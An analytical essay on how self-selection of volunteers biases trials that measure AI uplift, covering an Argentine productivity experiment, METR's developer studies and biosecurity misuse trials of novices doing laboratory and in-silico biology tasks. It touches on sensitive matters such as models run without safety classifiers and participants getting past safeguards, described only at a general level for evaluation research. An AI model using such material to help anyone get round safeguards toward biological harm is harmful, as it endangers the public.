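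The Zurich study also shows that a demographic difference need not bias a result. Law students made up 25% of participants but 16% of non-participants, and the shares for medicine were 18% and 7%. Arts students were heavily under-represented. Yet participants and non-participants gave almost identical amounts. A demographic imbalance biases an average only if the outcome (for uplift, the gain from AI) varies with that trait or with something linked to it.

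The choice of whom to invite affected the results more than who accepted. In a second study, Falk and colleagues recruited 295 students and 1,001 residents of Zurich for the same trust game. Both groups sent similar amounts, but the students returned 15% less. This difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for age, marital status, politics and other background characteristics. Both groups were volunteers, so the study compares recruitment pools and does not measure how volunteers differ from non-volunteers in the same pool.

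These findings offer little reassurance about AI trials, because generosity and attitude to risk are not obvious causes of a large or small gain from a chatbot. The Melbourne flyer also mentioned only future laboratory experiments. List cites another experiment in which people could avoid being asked to share money, and those who left shared far less. An advert that mentions AI similarly lets people decide whether to take part based on the trait that matters.

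### A full recruitment record from an AI experiment

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* is one of the few AI studies that report how many people they invited, and it shows that the fraction who remain can be small. Between September and November 2025, three survey companies in Argentina invited panel members aged 25 to 45 with at least a high-school diploma to an online experiment. Participants had to answer an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant, and good answers earned up to about $18 in gift cards.

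| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Received an invitation | 74,449 | 100% |
| Entered the website | 3,002 | 4.0% |
| Entered it on a computer | 2,445 | 3.3% |
| Consented | 1,858 | 2.5% |
| Answered the background questions | 1,802 | 2.4% |
| Met the criteria and entered random assignment | 1,795 | 2.4% |
| Finished | 1,188 | 1.6% |
| Stayed in the analysis after quality checks | 1,174 | 1.6% |

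More than 71,000 people dropped out before reaching the website, and it is unknown how many of them read the invitation. Everyone invited had already joined a survey panel, so even the full list of invitees consisted of volunteers. The study lost phone users mostly through screening, because it required a computer, though some people could presumably have switched devices. This requirement excluded a slightly larger share of less educated people.

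Later dropout seems to have introduced little bias. Completion rates were 64% with the AI and 66% without it, and people who finished resembled those who didn't on the recorded characteristics. The researchers couldn't make the same comparison for people who never joined the study, because those people answered no questions. Assuming a participation rate of 2.4%, List's illustrative values imply a sign-up bias of about 70% of the true effect, but the Argentine data neither confirm nor refute that figure.

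### How the education mix moves the average

Education is one trait for which the Argentine data allow a direct calculation. The researchers put people who had completed more than half of a degree or similar course in the high-education group, and everyone else in the low-education group. AI raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations in the low-education group and by 0.834 in the high-education group. If s is the share of a sample with less education, its average effect is

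1.242s + 0.834(1 − s)

| Share with less education | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.87 |
| 30% | 0.96 |
| 44% (the actual sample) | 1.01 |
| 50% | 1.04 |
| 70% | 1.12 |
| 90% | 1.20 |

Every ten-point change in the percentage of participants with less education moves the average by 0.04. Suppose that half of the target population has less education, and that better-educated people are twice as likely to join, in line with the direction of the psychology findings. One third of the sample would then have less education, and the trial's average would be 0.97, about 7% below the true average of 1.04. A trial that recruited only students and graduates would have an average of 0.83, which is 20% too low.

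So education alone is unlikely to produce a bias as large as the one in List's calibration, because the two groups' gains are too similar. A much larger bias would have to come from other traits, including unrecorded ones. The calculation also assumes that, within each education group, the people who joined gain as much as those who didn't. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, which is far weaker than current models. With a stronger model, the difference between the groups could be larger, smaller or reversed.

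The education mix affects absolute success rates with AI much less than it affects uplift. With AI, 84.1% of the low-education group and 88.1% of the high-education group found the root cause of the business problem. Without it, the figures were 49.5% and 64.7%. A sample of only high-education people would therefore overstate the low-education group's success rate with AI by 4 points and understate its uplift by 11 points.

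### Do online panels attract people who already use AI?

In the Argentine sample, 68% of the low-education group and 77% of the high-education group said they had used AI before, or about 73% overall. Of those who worked without the assistant, 62% asked to see it when the researchers offered afterwards. These figures suggest that participants were familiar with AI and curious about it, but they don't show that panel members use AI more than other Argentines. Testing that would require asking a random sample of Argentine adults of similar age and education the same question at about the same time.

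To illustrate the effect of oversampling AI users, suppose that half of the target population had used AI before, and that experienced users gained 1.2 standard deviations and newcomers 0.8. The true average gain would be 1.0, but a sample with 73% experienced users would give 1.09. This 9% overestimate would roughly cancel the 7% underestimate from education, but researchers could not rely on the two errors cancelling in a real study.

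Some user data come without an invitation list. Public model-voting sites ask visitors to choose the better of two chatbot answers, and other projects collect chat logs that users donate. The participation rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people considered taking part and decided not to. Contributors also choose their own questions, and the keenest can contribute many times. If one visitor casts 200 votes and a hundred others cast one each, that visitor supplies two thirds of the data. Counting each person once would fix that imbalance, but the data would still leave out people who never visit.

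People who donate their chat logs may also differ from those who don't, and sex research has faced a similar problem. In the mid-twentieth century, Alfred Kinsey and his colleagues interviewed some 20,000 Americans about their sexual behaviour, and critics suspected that people willing to talk about it were unusual. Rosnow and Rosenthal describe how the psychologists Abraham Maslow and James Sakoda tested this by having Kinsey recruit students from Maslow's classes. The students who volunteered had higher self-esteem than those who didn't. Maslow had earlier found that people with high self-esteem reported less conventional sex lives, so he and Sakoda inferred that Kinsey's figures were too high, though they hadn't measured that bias directly.

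Similarly, people who ask a chatbot about an illness, a crime or a failing marriage may be less willing to donate the conversation. If so, donated logs understate how often people use AI for such things. This is an inference too, and checking it would require some information about the conversations people kept private.

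## When developers refuse to work without AI

An advert for a study of AI probably attracts people who like AI, but those people have a reason to stay out if the study also takes AI away for half of their work. In List's model, a larger expected gain normally makes people more willing to join. But a programmer who already pays for an AI assistant gets nothing new by joining, and has to work without it on the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Programmers who expect more from AI are then less willing to take part, so sorting on gains becomes negative and the trial underestimates uplift. METR seems to have run into this problem between its first trial of AI coding tools and its second.

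### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. The participants were 16 experienced open-source developers. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR recruited through professional contacts, online forums and messages to active contributors. Fifty-one people filled in an interest form, METR kept about 20 who had enough experience and time, and a few of those left early. METR paid participants $150 an hour.

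Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, ideally in pieces of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed on that task. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. Otherwise, they could not use generative AI. Developers timed themselves, and finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden.

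Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression:

log T = α + βA + δ log F + ε

T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it wasn't, F is the developer's forecast of the time needed without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The percentage change in time from allowing AI is e^β − 1. Including F adjusts for difficulty, which mattered because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder. In a plain comparison of average times, developers took 34% longer with AI allowed. The regression estimates a slowdown of 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

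The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Self-selection could already have affected this trial. Becker and colleagues raise the possibility that developers who relied heavily on AI had declined to take part. Nobody gave that reason during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they were unlikely to join again because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Participants also said their tasks were smaller than usual, partly because METR had asked for short ones. One has since said they held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

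Attrition was small and fairly even between the two conditions. Three developers left 7 AI-disallowed tasks unfinished, and four left 6 AI-allowed tasks unfinished. Among developers who left no tasks unfinished, the slowdown was 21%. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because a task proved too hard, and told METR that the AI rule did not influence those decisions.

### The study that began in August 2025

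In the second half of 2025, many open-source developers took up agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out multi-step programming tasks with little supervision. METR started a new study in August with the same basic design as its first trial, but cut the pay to $50 an hour. In February, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

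| Group | Developers | Hourly pay | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero. The change from +19% to −18% does not reliably measure how much the tools improved, because only ten of the original sixteen developers returned and they may not be typical of the group. METR calls the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing.

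Some developers did not take part at all because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they chose themselves. METR found that the share of such developers had grown, but its update gives no number for them, so nobody can put a participation rate into List's formula. One developer from the first trial, when invited back, wrote of being "torn" between helping with the research and liking AI too much to give it up.

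Others joined but kept some of their work out of the study. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The share of tasks withheld could be much smaller or larger. One of these developers said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their AI-disallowed tasks. If developers give up on the tasks that take longest without AI, this attrition makes AI look less useful than it is. Adjusting for developers' forecasts corrects this bias only for tasks they expected to be difficult.

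### How withheld tasks lower the estimate

Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take two hours without AI. AI saves six minutes on each of eight tasks and cuts the other two to half an hour each. The table shows what a trial would find on average if the developer submitted all ten, or held back one or both of the tasks that AI helps most.

| Tasks held back | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Measured change |
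|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 16.2 | −19% |
| One | 18 | 15.7 | −13% |
| Both | 16 | 15.2 | −5% |

Withholding tasks can even make a trial show a slowdown when AI saves time overall. If AI made each of the eight ordinary tasks six minutes slower instead of faster, it would still save 11% of the developer's time over all ten, but a trial of the eight would show a 5% slowdown.

METR thinks the bias is limited because selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. That depends on how long the missing tasks are. Let m be the change in time on submitted tasks, h the change on withheld ones, and w the withheld tasks' share of all the hours the work would take without AI. The change over all the work is then

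(1 − w)m + wh

METR's figure for new developers, −4%, can serve as m. If withheld tasks make up a tenth of the hours and AI halves the time they take, the overall change is still modest, at about −9%. But if a developer submits 20 two-hour tasks and withholds one that would take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, the overall change is −33%, because the missing task is only one of 21 but accounts for a third of the hours.

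### Did the missing developers expect more from AI?

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up. That follows only if the developers and tasks missing from the study had high expected gains from AI, those expectations correlate at least somewhat with real gains, and the pay cut did not drive away developers who gain little.

There is good evidence that developers' expectations of AI affected which tasks they submitted. Developers said they withheld tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared 2 hours with AI to 20 hours without it, and was clearly thinking about time saved.

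Refusing to work without AI is weaker evidence of a large speedup when developers decline a whole study than when they withhold single tasks, because people can dislike working without AI for reasons other than speed. One participant compared going back to the old way with crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber, a complaint about effort as much as time. In METR's first trial, some developers said that AI made their work less tiring, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study, although AI had slowed down three quarters of the group. Someone who refuses to work without AI for comfort might save a lot of time with it, or none. METR could have learned more by asking developers who declined to take part for the same forecasts it collected from participants.

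### Do developers know where AI helps them?

The first trial appears to weaken METR's inference. Developers expected AI to reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%, an error of 43 percentage points. Their estimates barely changed after they had done the work. If developers misjudge their own speedup this badly, their refusal to work without AI may not be evidence that the speedup is large.

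Developers' error about AI's average benefit doesn't matter here. Sign-up bias depends on the covariance between taking part and benefiting from AI, and task-selection bias depends on the covariance between submitting a task and AI's benefit on that task. If every developer overestimated AI's benefit by 43 points on every task, they would still hold back the tasks it helped most. METR's inference requires developers to rank tasks roughly correctly by how much AI helps, which is a much weaker requirement than knowing how much time it saves.

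Becker and colleagues found encouraging evidence that developers knew roughly which tasks suited AI, even though they were wrong about whether it helped overall. AI didn't slow developers down on tasks where they forecast that it would save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown grew steadily as the forecast saving shrank. However, the groups of tasks were small, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any one comparison of this kind.

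The second study's data support the same conclusion, though weakly. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis posted on a forum, estimates a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This is mild support at best, because TFD gives no margin of error and chose the one-hour cutoff partly to widen the gap.

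There is much less evidence that the *developers* who expect most from AI are the ones who gain most. In the first trial, AI slowed people who had used Cursor before about as much as people who hadn't. One developer with more than 50 hours of experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which could suggest that heavy users benefit. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed that person down, and adding their tasks brings the estimate for experienced users to roughly zero. Two people are too few to settle the question, and skill may matter more with the agents of late 2025 than it did with Cursor in the spring.

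The withheld tasks very probably pushed METR's estimate down. The missing developers may have lowered it too, but that is closer to a guess.

TFD also calculates how large the combined effect might be. It assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, that the missing tasks resemble the ones with high forecasts, and that the missing developers resemble the participant with the largest estimated speedup, 25%. The result is a speedup of about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to lean high and doesn't present the result as a best guess. The true speedup could still be higher, because the calculation uses values from tasks that developers were willing to submit, which may include nothing like a 20-hour task that AI finishes in two hours.

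### What the pay cut may have done

METR believes the lower rate also contributed to the selection. Plausibly, $150 an hour made up for the tedium of working without AI better than $50 did. The developers who left would then be the ones who valued AI most, and the pay cut would have made the underestimate worse.

The pay cut could instead have made the estimate too high. Developers with well-paid work elsewhere have the least reason to accept $50 an hour, and many of them are presumably senior developers who know their code well. In the first trial, Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best. If the cut drove away experts who gain little from AI, the remaining sample would gain more than the average developer.

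The comparison between returning and new developers doesn't help much. METR widened its recruitment to smaller and newer projects, where the first trial gave reason to expect AI to be more useful, yet the new developers had the smaller estimated speedup. The intervals are so wide that this could easily be chance. METR also cut the pay rate for everyone while better agents were spreading, so it can't separate the effect of the pay cut from the effect of the tools. Zhong and colleagues found that moderate changes in payment made little difference, but their finding doesn't cover a cut as large as METR's, which was two thirds.

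The pay cut probably did not fully offset the effect of the withheld tasks, since developers themselves said they withheld tasks and nobody has reported experts leaving in large numbers.

### A lower bound on what?

"Lower bound" here describes the likely direction of the bias. It doesn't mean the true speedup must be at least 4%, or 18% for the returning group. Both intervals extend to a 9% slowdown, so even for the tasks in the study, chance could have made AI look more helpful than it was.

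The size of the speedup also depends on how it is defined, because people change what they work on once they have AI. In a note published in May, METR (2026) describes an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing code changes, where each document or code change takes an hour. If AI halves the time for a code change and the engineer still divides the day equally, they produce four documents and eight code changes.

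- The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%.
- The new day's work would once have taken 12 hours instead of eight, an uplift of 50%.
- The value of a day's work rises by something in between. If value is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises by 41%.

METR shows that this order holds generally for people who divide their time to get the most value and who judge AI's effects accurately. The second condition is doubtful because the developers' forecasts were inaccurate.

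A task might take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If the developer would have done it either way, AI saves 18 hours, and a trial that leaves the task out misses that saving. If the developer would never have spent 20 hours on it, the gain is the value of the finished task minus the value of the two hours spent on it, which may be very little. Some developers also told METR that they had begun to choose tasks that suit AI. The tasks they submitted may therefore suit AI better than the work they did before AI, so the trial could overstate the uplift on that older work. METR's lower bound is most convincing as a claim about time saved on the work developers do now.

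Timekeeping probably adds to the underestimate. Developers using agents often worked on something else while the agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. If they counted some of the waiting as work, the recorded times for AI-allowed tasks are too long.

### METR's other estimates from 2026

METR is redesigning the trial and considering fixed tasks, among other options. Meanwhile, it has estimated uplift in ways that don't require anyone to give up AI. These estimates are far higher, but self-selection affects them too, often in the opposite direction.

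METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January. An AI model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Dividing that estimate by the time the staff member spent gave time-savings factors of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on real uplift, because people use Claude Code mainly where they expect it to help, and the transcripts don't cover their other work. In a sample of eight code changes by one staff member, nearly half of the estimated hours were for work they wouldn't have done without AI. The person with the highest figure typically had more than two agents running at once. METR thinks its trials may have undervalued this way of working by comparing tasks one at a time.

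METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who use AI more reported larger gains, so the sample may well overrepresent enthusiasts. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown in a different group of people. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects that they had learned from the first trial to distrust their impressions, though they may have overcorrected.

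In a July note for METR, Kwa (2026) estimates uplift from code output, which requires neither volunteers nor self-reports. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Assuming each line is as good and as concise as before, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher there gets done. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The estimate has no control group, and the amount of code can grow faster than the amount of useful work.

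## From law-abiding volunteers to attackers

METR could ask developers why they had turned down its study, and higher pay might have persuaded some of them to take part. Researchers who study misuse can't question or recruit attackers this way, because attackers won't give a real name and let researchers log every search. No ethics board would approve a study that taught attackers laboratory skills either, so misuse trials rely on proxy participants such as students.

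The procedures that make a trial safe and ethical also remove volunteers who resemble attackers. Volunteers learn from the consent form that researchers will watch them, which deters people with something to hide. Safety rules exclude people who won't follow instructions. Researchers may also screen people's backgrounds, as Gupta and colleagues did with coursework. The participants in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* were Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, so its staff have presumably passed more background checks than most volunteers.

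List's formula for sign-up bias can't handle this situation. It divides by the participation rate, and among attackers that rate is effectively zero. The volunteers come from a different population altogether, so the bias is

E(β | volunteer) − E(β | attacker)

Researchers can estimate the average uplift among volunteers, but they can never observe it among attackers. Even with a complete record of who answered the invitation, they couldn't determine the size or direction of the bias. Anyone who applies a misuse trial's results to attackers has to argue from what is known about how the two groups differ.

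### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices from the Boston area. It advertised for participants at universities, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. They had to be adults with adequate English, have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and be free for 39 four-hour sessions, five days a week. Active Site paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol.

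Those terms suit students on their summer break, and 81% of the participants were undergraduates. Half were in biological sciences and about a third in other technical subjects, though 84% scored 10 or less out of 30 on a survey of biology experience. The 127 participants who took a non-verbal reasoning test at the end of the study averaged about 115, one standard deviation above the general population's average of 100.

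Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who refused random assignment. A randomised trial can't avoid that rule, but it excludes people who would take part only if they could use AI, much like the developers METR lost. The trial's flow diagram begins at allocation, so it doesn't show how many people saw the adverts or lost interest when they heard about random assignment.

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before assignment. They then worked alone, with no teaching except on safety, on five tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers chose harmless materials and kept the tasks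 unconnected so that nobody practised a dangerous procedure from start to finish. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, one of which was cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing).

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, everyone assigned | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, everyone assigned | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
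| Cell culture, per-protocol sample | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The p-values are one-sided and test only whether AI helped. The per-protocol sample is the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. Average attendance was 37 of the 39 sessions, and the 25 people who attended fewer than 35 were almost evenly divided between the groups. Only four of them completed the cell-culture task, two from each group. Excluding these 25 people therefore raises both success rates and widens the gap from 13.6 to 17.2 percentage points.

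Only the per-protocol result is statistically significant at the usual threshold, but the full result is safer because people choose after assignment whether to keep attending. Serious bias seems unlikely here because attrition was so even between groups, though worst-case assumptions about the people who left would allow a wider range of effects.

The result for the core tasks is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later fitted a model that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people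 reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group.

### A much larger gain on computer tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a far bigger effect. The study, by the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, took place entirely on computers and had two cohorts. In one, ten people, mostly from non-scientific fields such as English and film, answered biology questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Most were in-person staff, and the pay was $28 an hour. In the other, 47 people who had technical backgrounds and could program typically did one long task each, either with or without AI, for $50 an hour. Some people in both cohorts had evaluated language models or worked on prompts before, so they had more practice than most novices at getting good answers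 from AI.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but the interval they give, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.5.

| | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| People | 153, mostly undergraduates in science subjects | 10 mostly from non-scientific fields, 47 programmers with technical backgrounds |
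| Tasks | Hands-on laboratory work | Questions and coding |
| Time | Up to 156 hours in all | Up to 13 hours per task |
| Models | Leading mid-2025 models, without safety classifiers | Many of the same models, plus an AI tool that writes research reports |
| Effect of AI | 1.42 times the chance of success on a typical task | 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer |

The participants may explain some of the difference in results, since experienced AI users probably gain more. But the studies also differ in every other way listed in the table, and nobody has run the same tasks with both groups, so the gap can't be attributed to selection.

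Results within the Scale AI study suggest that the effect of AI depends heavily on the task. On one coding task, the average score was 17% without AI and 78% with it. On a long virology task, people without AI scored 58% and people with it scored 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both tasks used the cohort of 47, with about 15 people on each, so recruitment can't explain much of the difference between the two results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI didn't help on the virology task because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left little for AI to find.

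Expressing the effect as a ratio also exaggerates the contrast between the studies. Scale AI's participants gained about 12 percentage points, slightly less than the 13.6 points Active Site's participants gained in cell culture. The ratios differ because so few people in the Scale AI study could answer correctly without AI, while more than half of Active Site's internet group succeeded at the cell culture task.

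### Wrong advice as a rival explanation

A weak result in the laboratory could mean that novices lack practical skill that no text can teach, that these novices used AI badly, or that the AI gave them bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, a policy research institute, reviewed the Active Site participants' chat transcripts and notebooks and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice.

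In one core task, participants had to choose materials from a supplied list and pick a method before doing any hands-on work. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group requested the correct materials but only 12 succeeded, which made the hands-on stage look like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials. The notebooks showed that 27 people, including four already counted as wrong, used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method.

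This left 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the excluded participants might have failed at the bench anyway. The 41% is probably too high for the whole group, because those who chose correctly despite bad advice may have been more able or careful.

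Still, better advice could have turned a result slightly against AI into a gain of about 14 percentage points over the internet group, with no change in who took part. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If all of them had used the right materials and method, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with the 16% who actually completed it and 18% of the internet group.

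For this task, wrong advice explains the weak result better than self-selection does, because the transcripts and notebooks record the errors directly. The users' prompting skill may still have mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do, so people better at prompting might have received better advice. The researchers also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, so a new trial with the same kind of students could well find more uplift.

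### Developers' own trials

Some of the trials most relevant to release decisions are much smaller than Active Site's. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI developers, lists a human trial for only one of them, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Anthropic hired them through SepalAI and Mercor, which supply people for AI work. Their recruits may well know more about AI than the average novice. Gupta and colleagues' trial of an Amazon model is an exception to the small samples, with 527 participants.

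Anthropic has since turned to participants with more training. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a trial with PhD-level biologists who had no expertise in bioweapons or defence. The description doesn't explain how Anthropic recruited them. They had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol, and graders counted critical failures, each of which would make the whole procedure fail. Twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, and ten using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The six people in the internet-only group did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group.

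In groups this small, one unusual person can shift the result. If one of six people has six more failures than expected, the group's average rises by one. An earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5, with ten AI users and a separate control group of eleven, found an average of 5.6 failures, fewer than in the trial of the newer Opus 4.6. Anthropic points out that the earlier participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Differences between the people in the two groups may also explain the gap.

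Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the company may omit uplift trials for new models that don't advance the frontier, because the result is unlikely to change its assessment. When it does, it relies more on earlier trials and the people who took part in them.

The right proxy for an attacker depends on the threat. One of Anthropic's risk thresholds concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. On paper, Active Site's students match that description better than biologists with doctorates. Anthropic's other threshold concerns a well-resourced team that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist, and students are poor proxies for members of such a team. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, warns in a note for METR (2026) that expert teams will be harder to recruit than novices were.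 The novice trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year.

### Would attackers gain as little as the volunteers?

Readers of the Active Site trial may be tempted to conclude that AI would have given attackers little help. That conclusion needs all of the following premises:

- AI helped the volunteers only a little.
- Attackers don't have more of the traits that make AI useful, such as determination, knowledge or skill with AI.
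- Attackers would work in conditions much like the trial's.
- The average person's gain is a good measure of the danger.

The trial only partly supports the claim that volunteers gained little. For the core tasks, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, concludes that AI probably had no large effect but showed signs of modest help with individual tasks.

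The remaining premises concern differences between the trial and a real attack. In the table below, "too high" means the difference makes the trial overstate how much AI would help an attacker.

| Difference from a real attack | Likely effect on the trial's estimate |
|---|---|
| Volunteers used models without safety classifiers | Too high |
| Volunteers without AI couldn't ask anyone for help, online or in person | Too high |
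| Many volunteers had little practice with AI | Too low, if attackers are skilled users |
| People who refused to work without AI couldn't join | Too low, if such people gain more |
| Volunteers used mid-2025 models | Too low for attackers with newer models |
| Attackers may be more determined and have more time | Unknown |
| Attackers may know more biology | Unknown |
| Attackers may work in teams | Unknown |
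| Volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory | Unknown |

The effect of safety classifiers depends on how well they work. In the Scale AI study, about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards, but people don't always mention such trouble, and developers have tightened safeguards since. The equipped laboratory certainly raised success rates, because attackers would have to find their own premises and supplies. Its effect on uplift is harder to predict, since AI might help a lot with those steps or hardly at all.

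Righetti writes that researchers don't yet know whether trials like Active Site's overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. That is a fair assessment for attackers in general, but for someone already good at using AI, with access to a 2026 model, the trial's estimate is more likely to be too low.

#### Determination and time

Attackers may care far more about success than a student paid by the hour does. Judging by their attendance, Active Site's volunteers made an effort, but they couldn't study the tasks outside their sessions and stopped after eight weeks, while an attacker might continue for years.

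More persistence can increase or reduce the difference AI makes. Suppose each month of work has a 5% chance of success without AI and a 10% chance with it.

| Months of work | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| 12 | 46% | 72% | 26 points |
| 60 | 95% | 99.8% | 4 points |

A short trial would understate the uplift for someone who persists for a year. It would be about right for someone who persists for five years, because they would nearly always succeed even without AI, though AI would make them succeed sooner. These monthly chances are invented, and a real attacker might run out of money, be caught or give up. The example shows only that greater determination doesn't imply greater uplift.

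#### Skill with AI

There is good evidence that novices fail to get the most out of AI. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often scored higher than novices using models. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that getting the best scientific work out of its models still takes considerable expertise in both science and AI.

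However, the Active Site data don't show that skilled users gained more. Participants who reported more experience with AI before the trial seemed to gain slightly less from it in cell culture, though this could be chance (p = 0.12). Those who used AI more heavily during the trial weren't significantly more likely to succeed. These comparisons are weak evidence, because self-reported experience is a poor measure of skill and people who struggle may ask more questions. Few of the volunteers were probably expert AI users, so the trial can't show what an expert would gain.

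Attackers' skill with AI tools is unknown. An attacker who has spent months using them would probably gain more than the volunteers did, but wanting to hurt people doesn't make someone good at prompting.

#### Knowledge of biology

Misuse trials often study novices, but not all real attackers have been novices. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with scientific training, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

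Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people can use AI better because they ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. Anthropic's September system card supports this, reporting that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while other users carried them forward. If so, a trial of novices understates what a trained attacker would gain. But a trained person also needs less help to begin with. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one cautioned that people may simply fail to notice errors outside their own field.

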